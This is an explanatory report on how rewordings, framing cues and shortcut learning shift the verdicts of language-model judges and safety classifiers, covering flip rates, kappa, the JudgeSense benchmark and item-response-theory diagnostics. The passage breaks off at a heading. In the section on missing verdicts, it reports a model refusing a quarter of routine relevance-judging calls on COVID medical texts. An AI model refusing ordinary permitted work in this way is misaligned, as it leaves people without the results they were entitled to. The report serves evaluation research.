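# How wording, framing cues and shortcuts change the judgments of language models

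## What does it mean for a model's verdict to depend on wording, cues or shortcuts?

Text classification means sorting writing into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, toxic or acceptable, and for or against immigration. For years the usual tool was a program trained for one task on thousands of hand-labelled examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work, because anyone can describe a category in ordinary words and get labels immediately. Social scientists use them to code political texts, AI companies use them to decide whether an answer is harmful, and websites have begun to use them to enforce rules. In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that the discussion site Reddit was introducing Rules Hub, a tool that uses language models to assess whether a post fits the intent of a community's rule. The older tool relied on keywords.

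A model's labels can change for reasons unrelated to the category. Sometimes rephrasing the request, attaching a name to the text or making the style more formal is enough. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers had terms for such effects before language models existed, and research on the models borrows from both fields.

### From a prompt to a verdict

A *judge* is a language model that labels, rates or compares texts. A *safety judge* is one that decides whether a text or a model's answer is harmful. The *prompt* is everything the judge receives, both the instruction and the item to judge. The *verdict* is the label, rating or choice the judge returns.

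OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the manual for a content moderation model, gives a typical layout for a moderation prompt. The policy has four parts: an instruction on what to do and how to answer, definitions of the key terms, criteria that separate violating content from permitted content, and a few short borderline examples. The prompt then has a slot for the content and ends with an instruction to answer 0 or 1. Social scientists use a similar document of definitions and labelling rules, which they call a *codebook*.

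OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that older classifiers infer the policy from what the examples marked unsafe have in common, without being given its text. A language model acting as a judge is given the written policy with every item, so a moderation team can change the rule by editing a paragraph, without retraining the model. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Because the written policy is part of the judge's input, the verdict can depend on any property of its text.

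Take an invented case. A local newspaper forbids threats in its comment section, and under an article about parking charges a reader writes, "Somebody should teach that councillor a lesson." The judge gets this prompt:

> Decide whether the comment threatens anyone. Answer 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.
>
> Comment: Somebody should teach that councillor a lesson.
>
> Answer (0 or 1):

Suppose the verdict is 0. The comment is borderline, since the lesson could be a beating or a lost election.

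### Three changes to one comment

The newspaper's editor now makes three changes, one at a time. The first is to the instruction, which becomes: "Does this comment contain a threat against a person? Reply with 1 for yes or 0 for no." This is a *rewording*, because the question is meant to be the same. The editor then restores the old instruction and adds a line above the comment: "Written by Peter Lund, a member of the opposition party." Added context such as an author, party or date is a *cue*. Finally, the editor removes the cue and changes the style of the comment: "It would be desirable for someone to teach the councillor a lesson." If any of these edits changes the model's verdict from 0 to 1 when it should not have mattered, that change is a *flip*.

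Most experiments on unstable verdicts alter the instruction, the context around the item, or the item's style. None of these changes is purely superficial. Adding "lol" to a comment makes it more casual but also more likely to be a joke, so the edit changes content as well as style. A cue in the context leaves the comment's words unchanged but gives the judge new information about them. Two instructions rarely mean exactly the same thing. For example, "contains a threat" might cover a comment that quotes somebody else's threat, while "threatens anyone" probably would not. OpenAI's guide advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", but even the small edit of deleting "usually" from a rule changes what the rule means.

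In other cases, there is little doubt that the change in wording is irrelevant. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of language models in psychological research, describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg replaced the headings "Case 1" and "Case 2" in moral dilemmas with "(A)" and "(B)". Many of the models' preferences reversed, even though it is hard to think of an ethical theory under which the headings matter.

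### Framing

Some rewordings suggest an answer. "Is this comment threatening?" and "Is this comment harmless?" are both about whether a comment is threatening or harmless, but each mentions only one of those options. *Framing* means presenting the same question or content in a way that suggests one answer. The idea comes from an experiment on people.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group, of 155, read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the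 other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme. Both groups had the same options, because saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, and the gamble also leaves 200 survivors on average in both versions.

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and odds involved in a choice. Wording shapes that conception, but so do the person's norms, habits and character. When language models are the judges, "frame" usually means the wording itself, which is the part an experimenter controls.

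The logic of the experiment carries over well to language models. In the disease problem, neither caution nor gambling is a mistake in itself, but it is inconsistent to switch between them when only the wording changes. Similarly, a judge that answers "yes" to both "Is this comment threatening?" and "Is this comment harmless?" has made a mistake somewhere, and an experimenter can know that without knowing whether the comment is a threat. Experiments on models can also be better controlled than experiments on people. Tversky and Kahneman had to compare two groups, while an experimenter can give both versions to the same model in separate sessions, so that memory of one doesn't affect the answer to the other.

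### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

When an experimenter changes a prompt's wording, cues or style, the model's verdict may flip. One possible reason is a *shortcut* in how the model reaches its verdict. The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintentional body language.

Clever Hans, a horse who performed in Germany in the early 1900s, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. He could apparently handle fractions and the calendar. A commission of 13 people, including a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, examined him in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the question, whether the questioner knew the answer, and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 answers right out of 56 when he could see the questioner, but only 2 out of 35 when he couldn't.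 He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst worked out that questioners tensed as the taps approached the right number and unknowingly relaxed when Hans reached it. The commission was right that nobody was cheating, but Hans was responding to a cue that accompanied the right answer instead of doing arithmetic.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) attribute many machine-learning failures to shortcuts. Of all the decision rules a network could follow, only some fit the training examples. Fewer also work on new examples from the same source, which is what an ordinary benchmark tests, and fewer still work on data from other sources. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails on data from other sources.

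In a simple demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer predicted shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended feature. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

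Less artificial cases follow the same pattern. One system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The language model BERT beat chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". "Shortcut" can also mean the feature itself, here the metal token or the word "not", which went together with the right label in training but does not make the label right.

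A judge may not be safe from this even when it has the rule in front of it. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that a correct label can come from the codebook's definition, from what the model already associates with the category's name, or from patterns in the labelled examples in the prompt. Experiments on three codebooks for political texts separated these sources by attaching definitions to different labels. The models rarely followed the reassigned definitions, but relabelling the examples did redirect their predictions. Suppose the newspaper's codebook counts a comment as a threat only if it mentions a specific act of violence. A judge could ignore that definition, use the everyday meaning of "threat", and still score well, because the two agree on most comments, though they may differ on the one about the councillor.

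### Who decides what is relevant?

The requirement behind this literature is that a verdict should not change when nothing relevant changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put it formally. Let $Z$ be some information that should not influence the prediction, such as the author's party, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. They call a predictor $f$ *counterfactually invariant* when swapping one value of $Z$ for another never alters its output:

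$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'.$$

In the newspaper's case, the verdict must come out the same for every party that the editor could put beside Peter Lund's name.

The definition takes $Z$ as given, but choosing $Z$ is the hard part. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave the choice to each analyst. In their example, a website predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will find it helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should presumably not change the prediction. But an enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, and the detail does help readers, so part of the link between enthusiasm and helpfulness is legitimate. Geirhos and colleagues face the same problem with their stars and moons, and remark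 that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

A toxicity classifier should sometimes give different scores to sentences that differ only in an identity word. One common fairness test swaps the identity words in a sentence and checks that the score stays the same. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a counterexample. Only the first is a frequent insult on internet forums, so a classifier that had to score them equally would miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence, and could harm the more vulnerable group.

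Cues about the author are especially hard to assess, because whether they should affect the verdict depends on the rule. If the newspaper's rule depends on whether the writer means to threaten, it helps to know that Lund is standing against the councillor in the next election, which makes an innocent reading more likely, or that he posted her home address last week, which makes it less likely. Human moderators commonly look at a poster's profile and history before they remove anything. If the rule covers only what the comment says, the same information should not affect the verdict, and a flip is a bias. Even when intent matters, the author's identity should change the verdict only on sentences that can be read in more than one way. "I'll be outside your house tonight with a bat" is a threat whichever party the writer belongs to. A cue that changes verdicts on sentences like that is much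 stronger evidence of bias than one that changes them on borderline sentences.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an edit as irrelevant to a criterion if it leaves the correct verdict under that criterion unchanged. Making a text more formal is therefore irrelevant when the question is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, but relevant when the question is about tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine its relevance, since changing a two-word quantifier can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it the same. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide which edits were relevant, because using a model to decide would have made the test circular.

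All of this assumes that there is a correct verdict. For the tasks that *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) considers, one exists only relative to a fully specified codebook, and errors come from either incomplete definitions or a failure to apply them properly. If the newspaper never decided whether a veiled menace counts as a threat, a flip on the councillor comment reflects a gap in the policy more than an error by the judge, and using a better model would not fill that gap.

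### Stable and wrong

When a yes-or-no question has a right answer and a judge's verdict flips between two wordings, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that flips on 20 per cent of such questions is therefore wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, averaged over the two wordings. Lin explains a similar limit that psychologists use for scores. A measure's correlation with a perfectly reliable criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to about 0.63.

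Consistent verdicts can still be invalid. A program that answers 0 to every comment never changes its verdict when the wording changes, but it misses every threat. Lin also describes how training text overrepresents majority views and stereotypes. The resulting bias pushes scores in the same direction each time, so they can be invalid even when they are perfectly reproducible.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found this combination of consistency and position bias in judges that companies use. They tested 21 models, many of them on repeated runs of the same comparisons between two chatbot answers. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge unaffected by position should give the first answer half of the wins. Two of the judges, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeated runs, but the share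 of wins they gave the first answer differed from one half by 0.192 and 0.125. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model of the same generation as Flash. The problem is far from universal, but testing whether a judge gives the same verdict on repeated runs will not reveal it.

Stability under irrelevant edits is a stricter test than repetition, but a judge can pass it and still judge poorly. Chen and colleagues measured both this stability and the share of *relevant* edits that change the verdict, using seven judges that had to decide whether scientific claims overreached their evidence. With the judges set to a comparable level of stability, verdicts stayed the same after about 94 per cent of the irrelevant edits but changed after only 32 per cent of the edits that should have changed them. The judges were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim ("in all basins"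 for "in this basin") than when it removed hedges and made the claim more certain.

Comparing verdicts with human labels is the obvious way to check accuracy directly, but it is less useful when a model can match the labels by using a shortcut. Chen and colleagues tested simple predictors that used only surface form on five public label sets. Given the items in pairs, these predictors matched 55 to 67 per cent of the labels, including 67 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a standard test set for judges.

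## How is the effect measured and told apart from random noise?

To measure the effect of a rewording, an experimenter runs both versions of the instruction on the same items and calculates the *flip rate*, the share of items whose verdicts differ. Suppose the newspaper's editor also wants to find toxic comments, and tries two wordings of that instruction on 100 comments. With each wording, the model marks 10 comments as toxic, and the verdicts match on 86 comments. The flip rate is 14 per cent, but the model marks only 3 comments as toxic under both wordings.

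The two prompts mostly disagree about which comments are toxic. Each marks 10 of the 100 comments, but only three of these are the same. Each prompt also marks seven that the other doesn't, which accounts for the 14 flips. The prompts agree on the 83 comments that neither marks, but those matches are easy to get because both prompts let nearly everything through.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Chance-corrected agreement* takes into account how often each label occurs. If each prompt had picked its 10 comments at random, both would mark a given comment with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would match on 82 comments out of 100 without any shared idea of toxicity. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

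$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of comments on which the two prompts matched, and $p_e$ is the share on which random picking would have made them match. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each prompt had marked 50 comments instead of 10, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 86 matches would have given a kappa of 0.72. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each label occurs, especially in moderation, where violations are usually rare.

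Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the correction for chance agreement to more than two sets of verdicts, and alpha also works for numerical ratings. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa treat a move from 4 to 3 as a smaller disagreement than a move from 4 to 1. None of these measures works when a judge gives every item the same label, because chance agreement is then 100 per cent and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero.

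Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but chance doesn't always explain the gap. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human votes on MT-Bench and found that a judge with 85 per cent raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance alone would explain that gap only if chance agreement were about 71 per cent. It should be nearer 33 per cent, because MT-Bench has three roughly equally common labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie). More likely, the 85 per cent leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa includes them. On RewardBench, which has only two labels, Claude Opus 4.6 had 94 per cent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.88, close to what the formula predicts when both labels are used equally often.

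### More than two wordings

An instruction can be reworded in many ways, so a flip rate between two wordings may depend on which two the experimenter picked. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) addresses this by checking whether a score matches the majority across five similar prompts. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures that use the whole spread of verdicts.

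Let $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_Q$ be $Q$ wordings of the same instruction. Averaging the judge's probability for label $y$ on item $x$ over all of them gives

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} p(y \mid x, \rho_i).$$

If each wording produces one definite verdict, this is simply the share of wordings that lead to label $y$. *Sensitivity* is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value for $K$ labels:

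$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{y=1}^{K} \bar p(y \mid x)\,\ln \bar p(y \mid x).$$

Sensitivity is 0 when every wording gives the same label and 1 when the wordings are spread evenly over all the labels. The scale isn't linear. If a model labels a comment harmless under 27 of 30 wordings and a threat under the other three, two wordings picked at random will give different labels about 19 per cent of the time, but the sensitivity is 0.47.

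*Consistency* compares two items, $x$ and $x'$, that have the same correct label:

$$C(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y=1}^{K} \left|\bar p(y \mid x) - \bar p(y \mid x')\right|.$$

Suppose two comments are both threats, and a judge labels one as a threat under 27 of 30 wordings but the other under only 12. Their consistency is 0.5. Unlike sensitivity, consistency can't be measured without correct labels, because the experimenter has to know which items belong to the same category. The two measures are meant to be read together. If a judge is sensitive but consistent, the same rewordings cause the same mistakes on all items of a category, and a better prompt may fix them. If it is also inconsistent, the problem may be the model. High consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since one that labels at random also scores close to 1. Its verdicts on any two items are spread across the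 labels in about the same way.

Errica and colleagues tested 30 wordings on four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. After they excluded cases with almost no sensitivity, the two measures were practically uncorrelated (−0.03). Describing each category in detail sometimes reduced sensitivity greatly. On one three-category task, it cut Mixtral's sensitivity from 0.203 to 0.013. But on a task that involved sorting questions by answer type, it slightly raised Llama 3's, from 0.127 to 0.141.

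Looking at individual items in that question-sorting task showed that much of the model's apparent oversensitivity came from a gap in the codebook. The ten questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive all asked for dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The intended category was "number", but nothing in the prompt said that a date counts as one. After the researchers added a sentence saying so, the share of correct verdicts on these ten questions, over all 30 wordings, rose from 51 to 86 per cent. This probably overstates the gain, because they tested the fix on the same questions that had suggested it.

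### Why the same prompt has to be run twice

A language model normally chooses each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts each time it is run. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero the model should always choose the likeliest word, but small rounding differences on the provider's computers can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. If the editor sees 14 flips after a rewording, but rerunning the original prompt would have produced 10, the new wording had much less effect than the flip rate suggests.

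Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this problem by having two small OpenAI models each compare the same two answers 50 times, for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. Some questions were much less stable than others. The median was only 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, but eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20 per cent for each judge. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which makes the test harder than most real comparisons.

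The 13.6 per cent is hard to use as a measure of pure noise for two reasons. The experiment shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the variation may be a response to position. Yagubyan also uses "flip rate" to mean the share of runs that depart from the majority, rather than the chance that two runs disagree. If 14 per cent of runs give the minority verdict on a two-way choice, two independent runs will disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24 per cent of the time. Comparing Yagubyan's kind of flip rate with a flip rate between two wordings would therefore understate the noise.

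An experimenter needs to measure how often a judge gives the same answer when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. This *repeat baseline* has to use the same items and the same counting method as the measure of agreement between wordings.

### JudgeSense

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) builds a benchmark around such a baseline. It has 880 items from existing collections with human labels, divided into four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is correct (factuality), rates how well a summary holds together from 1 to 5 (coherence), picks the passage that better answers a query (relevance), or picks the better of two chatbot responses (preference). Each task has five instructions, and every item comes with two of them. One factuality pair is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request to answer yes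 or no. The statement being judged is identical in both prompts.

Each judge sees an item four times, twice under each wording. The score is the agreement across wordings minus the agreement on the identical prompt:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}}.$$

If a judge gives matching verdicts on 80 per cent of items after a rewording and on 95 per cent when the same prompt is repeated, its score is −0.15. This means that rewording leads to 15 more mismatches per 100 items than noise alone.

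The subtraction has an awkward property. Suppose a judge chooses label $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other. Its expected agreement across wordings is the sum of $p_k q_k$, and its expected agreement on repeats, averaged over the two wordings, is half the sum of $p_k^2 + q_k^2$. The difference simplifies to

$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

A noise-free judge that always says "toxic" under one wording and never under the other scores −1. A noisy judge that says "toxic" 70 per cent of the time under one wording and 30 per cent under the other also reverses its usual verdict, but it scores only −0.16. This judge agrees with itself on just 58 per cent of repeats, so its agreement can't fall much further when the wording changes. A judge that tossed a coin would score exactly 0, the same as a perfectly stable judge.

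A model that often changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated can show little measured loss from rewording. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on 63.0 per cent of repeats and 62.8 per cent of reworded prompts, so its score of −0.002 is almost no evidence about its sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the coherence task in two ways. Through direct calls, its agreement was 0.998 on repeats and 0.792 across wordings, a loss of 0.206. Through an agent harness (software that runs a model through longer tasks), which sent the items in batches of 50 and did not let them set the temperature, agreement fell to 0.684 on repeats and 0.560 across wordings. The measured loss shrank to 0.124 even though Haiku was less stable on both measures.

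To address this, they draw no conclusions where repeat agreement is below 0.90. This removes 11 of the 98 scored combinations of judge and task, six of them on coherence. The rule is sensible, but it can't correct the distortion in combinations just above the cut-off.

### What rewording cost the judges

The main test covered 25 judges from eight companies, nearly all at temperature zero. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks:

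| Task | Answers allowed | Items | Judges included | Average change in agreement | Clearly larger than 0.02, clustering by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 250 | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 130 | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 250 | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

For the last column, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the average loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest effect they considered worth caring about. Showing that the losses differ from zero would prove little, because the formula above gives a negative number whenever two wordings lead to even slightly different probabilities. They acknowledge choosing the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

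Clustering by vendor accounts for similarities between models from the same company. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 share much of their training, so if all three make errors on the same wording, that is less than three independent pieces of evidence. Treating every model as independent made the averages look 1.4 to 1.6 times as precise as they were, and all four tasks passed the threshold. When the analysis grouped models by company, preference and relevance no longer passed. Grouping doesn't remove errors that models from different companies have in common. Testing only closely related models can also be misleading. An interim version of the study used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. Among the 25 judges, the gap between the most and least stable on coherence was 0.270, larger than the typical judge's gap between its best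 and worst task, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

Coherence stands out partly because it is rated from 1 to 5, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Most of the disagreements were by a single point. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, or from three times the loss on factuality to about 1.3 times. On a two-label task, a judge that moves from a confident yes to a hesitant yes counts as perfectly stable, so the losses on preference and relevance may be small partly because two labels can't capture such shifts.

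Newer judges did somewhat better, but not reliably. Of the sixteen judges with a usable score on all four tasks, the newest Gemini model, 3.7 Flash, was the most stable on average, and the two newest Qwen models came fourth and fifth. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B were near the bottom, but the least stable was Llama 4 Scout, a fairly recent model. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332 and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 0.062, though noise may account for some of Gemini's good result, because its repeat agreement there was 0.902, barely above the cut-off. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about age, because newer models also differ from older ones in maker, size and training. Size did not predict stability within the Qwen 3 family. On relevance, the 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.004, against 0.032 for the 8-billion version and 0.036 for the 32-billion one. The sample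 leans towards small and medium-sized models and has none from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about the strongest judges now available.

### When a judge gives no verdict

Some answers are not verdicts, and how they are treated can matter as much as the formula. The relevance task uses items from a collection of medical texts about COVID-19. In 1,000 calls on this task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 answers that the scoring program could not read. Haiku received the same prompts and never refused.

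JudgeSense drops refusals and counts unreadable answers as disagreements. Sonnet's answers were unreadable 33 per cent of the time under one set of wordings and 12 per cent under the other, so much of its apparent loss of 0.158 came from failing to answer in the right format. The averages exclude this figure anyway because Sonnet's repeat agreement was below 0.90. Dropping refusals is also a problem, because a rewording can affect whether a judge answers at all. Sonnet's agreement across wordings could have been anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on how it would have answered the items it declined.

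### The withdrawn first version

The first version of JudgeSense shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew it after review. Its 75 items were written directly into the program, although the paper said they came from established benchmarks. The right answer came first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" looked both accurate and stable. Eight of the nine judges did this on the preference task and received a perfect stability score.

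One of the factuality instructions also reversed the meaning of the answers by asking whether a response contained errors. A judge that correctly answered "yes" to "Is this accurate?" and "no" to "Does this contain errors?" was scored as having flipped. As a result, eight of the nine judges had nearly identical flip rates of about 37 per cent. Once the reversal was corrected, those eight gave consistent answers on every pair. The researchers now point out that the uniformity should have raised suspicion, because a flip rate that hardly varies between very different models probably comes from the test.

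Before its release, the rebuilt benchmark also had faults, including one where the choice of instruction pair gave away the correct answer. The team caught these faults by checking how often rules that require no understanding of the text would be right. In the released version, always choosing "A", choosing the longer text, or choosing the passage that shares more words with the query is right 48 to 54 per cent of the time. Each comparison now appears in both orders.

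One central assumption, that the two instructions in a pair mean the same thing, remains unverified. An automatic check confirms that they allow the same answers, don't reverse the meaning of "yes" and stick to the task's vocabulary. It doesn't test whether a careful reader would answer both the same way, and neither people nor models have rated the pairs for equivalence. Most pairs look harmless, but one preference instruction asks for the "better" response and another for the "stronger" one, and a person could reasonably find a blunt answer stronger and a tactful one better. A judge that answered differently for that reason would lose points. Because the same instructions recur across items, there are only 40 pairs, so checking them would take little work.

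### Separating the text from the prompt

Agreement scores treat all changes of rating alike. A rewording that makes a judge stricter with every text could produce the same flip rate as one that makes it worse at telling good texts from bad ones. Exam boards have a similar problem separating a student's ability from a question's difficulty, and they use a family of statistical models called *item response theory* to do it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies these models to judges, with texts in place of students and versions of the prompt in place of questions.

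In their model, text $j$ has an underlying quality $\theta_j$ that is the same under every prompt. The probability that it gets a rating of at least $k$ under prompt $p$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\right)}.$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of reaching rating $k$, so a stricter prompt has higher thresholds. The slope $\alpha_p$ describes how sharply the ratings distinguish texts on either side of a threshold.

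The researchers compute two diagnostics from the fitted model. For *prompt consistency*, they group texts by rating and measure how much estimated quality varies within the groups. They then check how much this figure differs between prompts, relative to its average, and accept a difference of up to 0.10. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variation in the quality estimates that reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and they accept values of at least 0.70.

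Seven judges each received the original prompt and three lightly edited versions: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o passed for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but not for coherence, where its prompt figure was 0.29. Judges of image quality had high marginal reliability (0.80 to 0.96) but prompt figures of 0.16 to 1.32, so their rankings were precise but depended on the prompt. More detailed instructions often helped. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models further, but it made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five criteria of the dialogue test.

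Choi and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models are more robust to prompt changes when they judge text. The larger of two Qwen 3 models was steadier on summaries, but on the helpfulness of chatbot answers it scored 0.37 against 0.27 for the smaller one, where lower is better. These results fit the uneven pattern in JudgeSense better than a simple rule that larger models are steadier.

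The method estimates the quality $\theta_j$ from the judge's ratings, so if a judge overrates long texts under every prompt, the model will treat length as quality. The experiment also did not include a second run of the original prompt, which would have shown how much of the variation was noise. Prompt consistency can miss a large change in verdicts. If one wording lowers every rating by one point, the same texts stay grouped together and the measure shows no difference. But a website that removes every comment rated 4 or higher for toxicity would leave up those that used to get a 4.

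## How far do verdicts move when only the instruction is reworded?

The first large studies of wording measured accuracy on test questions, which gives only a lower limit on how many answers changed. If a rewording lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points, at least 20 per cent of its answers have changed. But accuracy can stay level while many answers change, if the gains and losses cancel.

### Early results from older models

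Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words of each prompt and changed only the formatting. They varied the capitalization, punctuation, spacing and numbering of options on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. On one task, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by 76 points between two formats, a figure later papers often quote. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and two formats picked at random would usually differ by less.

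Formatting also sometimes changed which model scored higher. When one of Llama 2 13B and 70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the lower-scoring model won by at least two points in another format about 14 per cent of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the words as well. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions for 25 of their 39 tasks, and about 200 paraphrases per task passed a human check. The ranking of the 20 models often depended on the paraphrase. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Small edits could also have opposite effects on closely related models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in requests for a word without a certain letter lowered Flan-T5 Large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5 XL's by 46.

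The models in both studies are several generations old, and many of Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks were word games with little resemblance to classification. Some of their results also look like scoring problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4 per cent when asked which of two words was longer, and 70 per cent when the two words were in quotation marks. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the model probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept.

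### Rigid scoring as an explanation

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. One common method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the option labels. This can fail when a prompt asks for an answer such as "I have chosen option B". A model that complies will start with "I", so the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its first word are poor evidence of its choice. Another method compares the words of the answer with those of the expected one. On one of their benchmarks, "Fifty years" gets half marks if the expected answer is "50 years".

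They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers in two ways. One was the usual automatic method. For the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash read each answer and decided whether it matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the automatic method put Gemma 2's accuracy anywhere from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also report a remaining range of 17 points, but 12 results with so small a standard deviation can't lie that far apart. The range was more likely 1.7 points.)

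Model rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured the correlation between the rankings under different templates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For the four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic method could recognise equivalent formulas, both methods gave 0.96.

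The explanation holds for at least some older models. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when a model scored the answers. It is less clear that the explanation accounts for the results of Sclar and colleagues, because their prompts included worked examples that showed the model what form its answer should take. Answers in an unexpected form should therefore have been rarer. Hua and colleagues did not rerun that experiment.

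Even where accuracy was steady, some answers changed between right and wrong. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues treat this as evidence of stability, but for the other 27 per cent, whether the model was right depended on the template. On GPQA the figure was 48 per cent. These counts also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.

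### The reply: who judges the judge?

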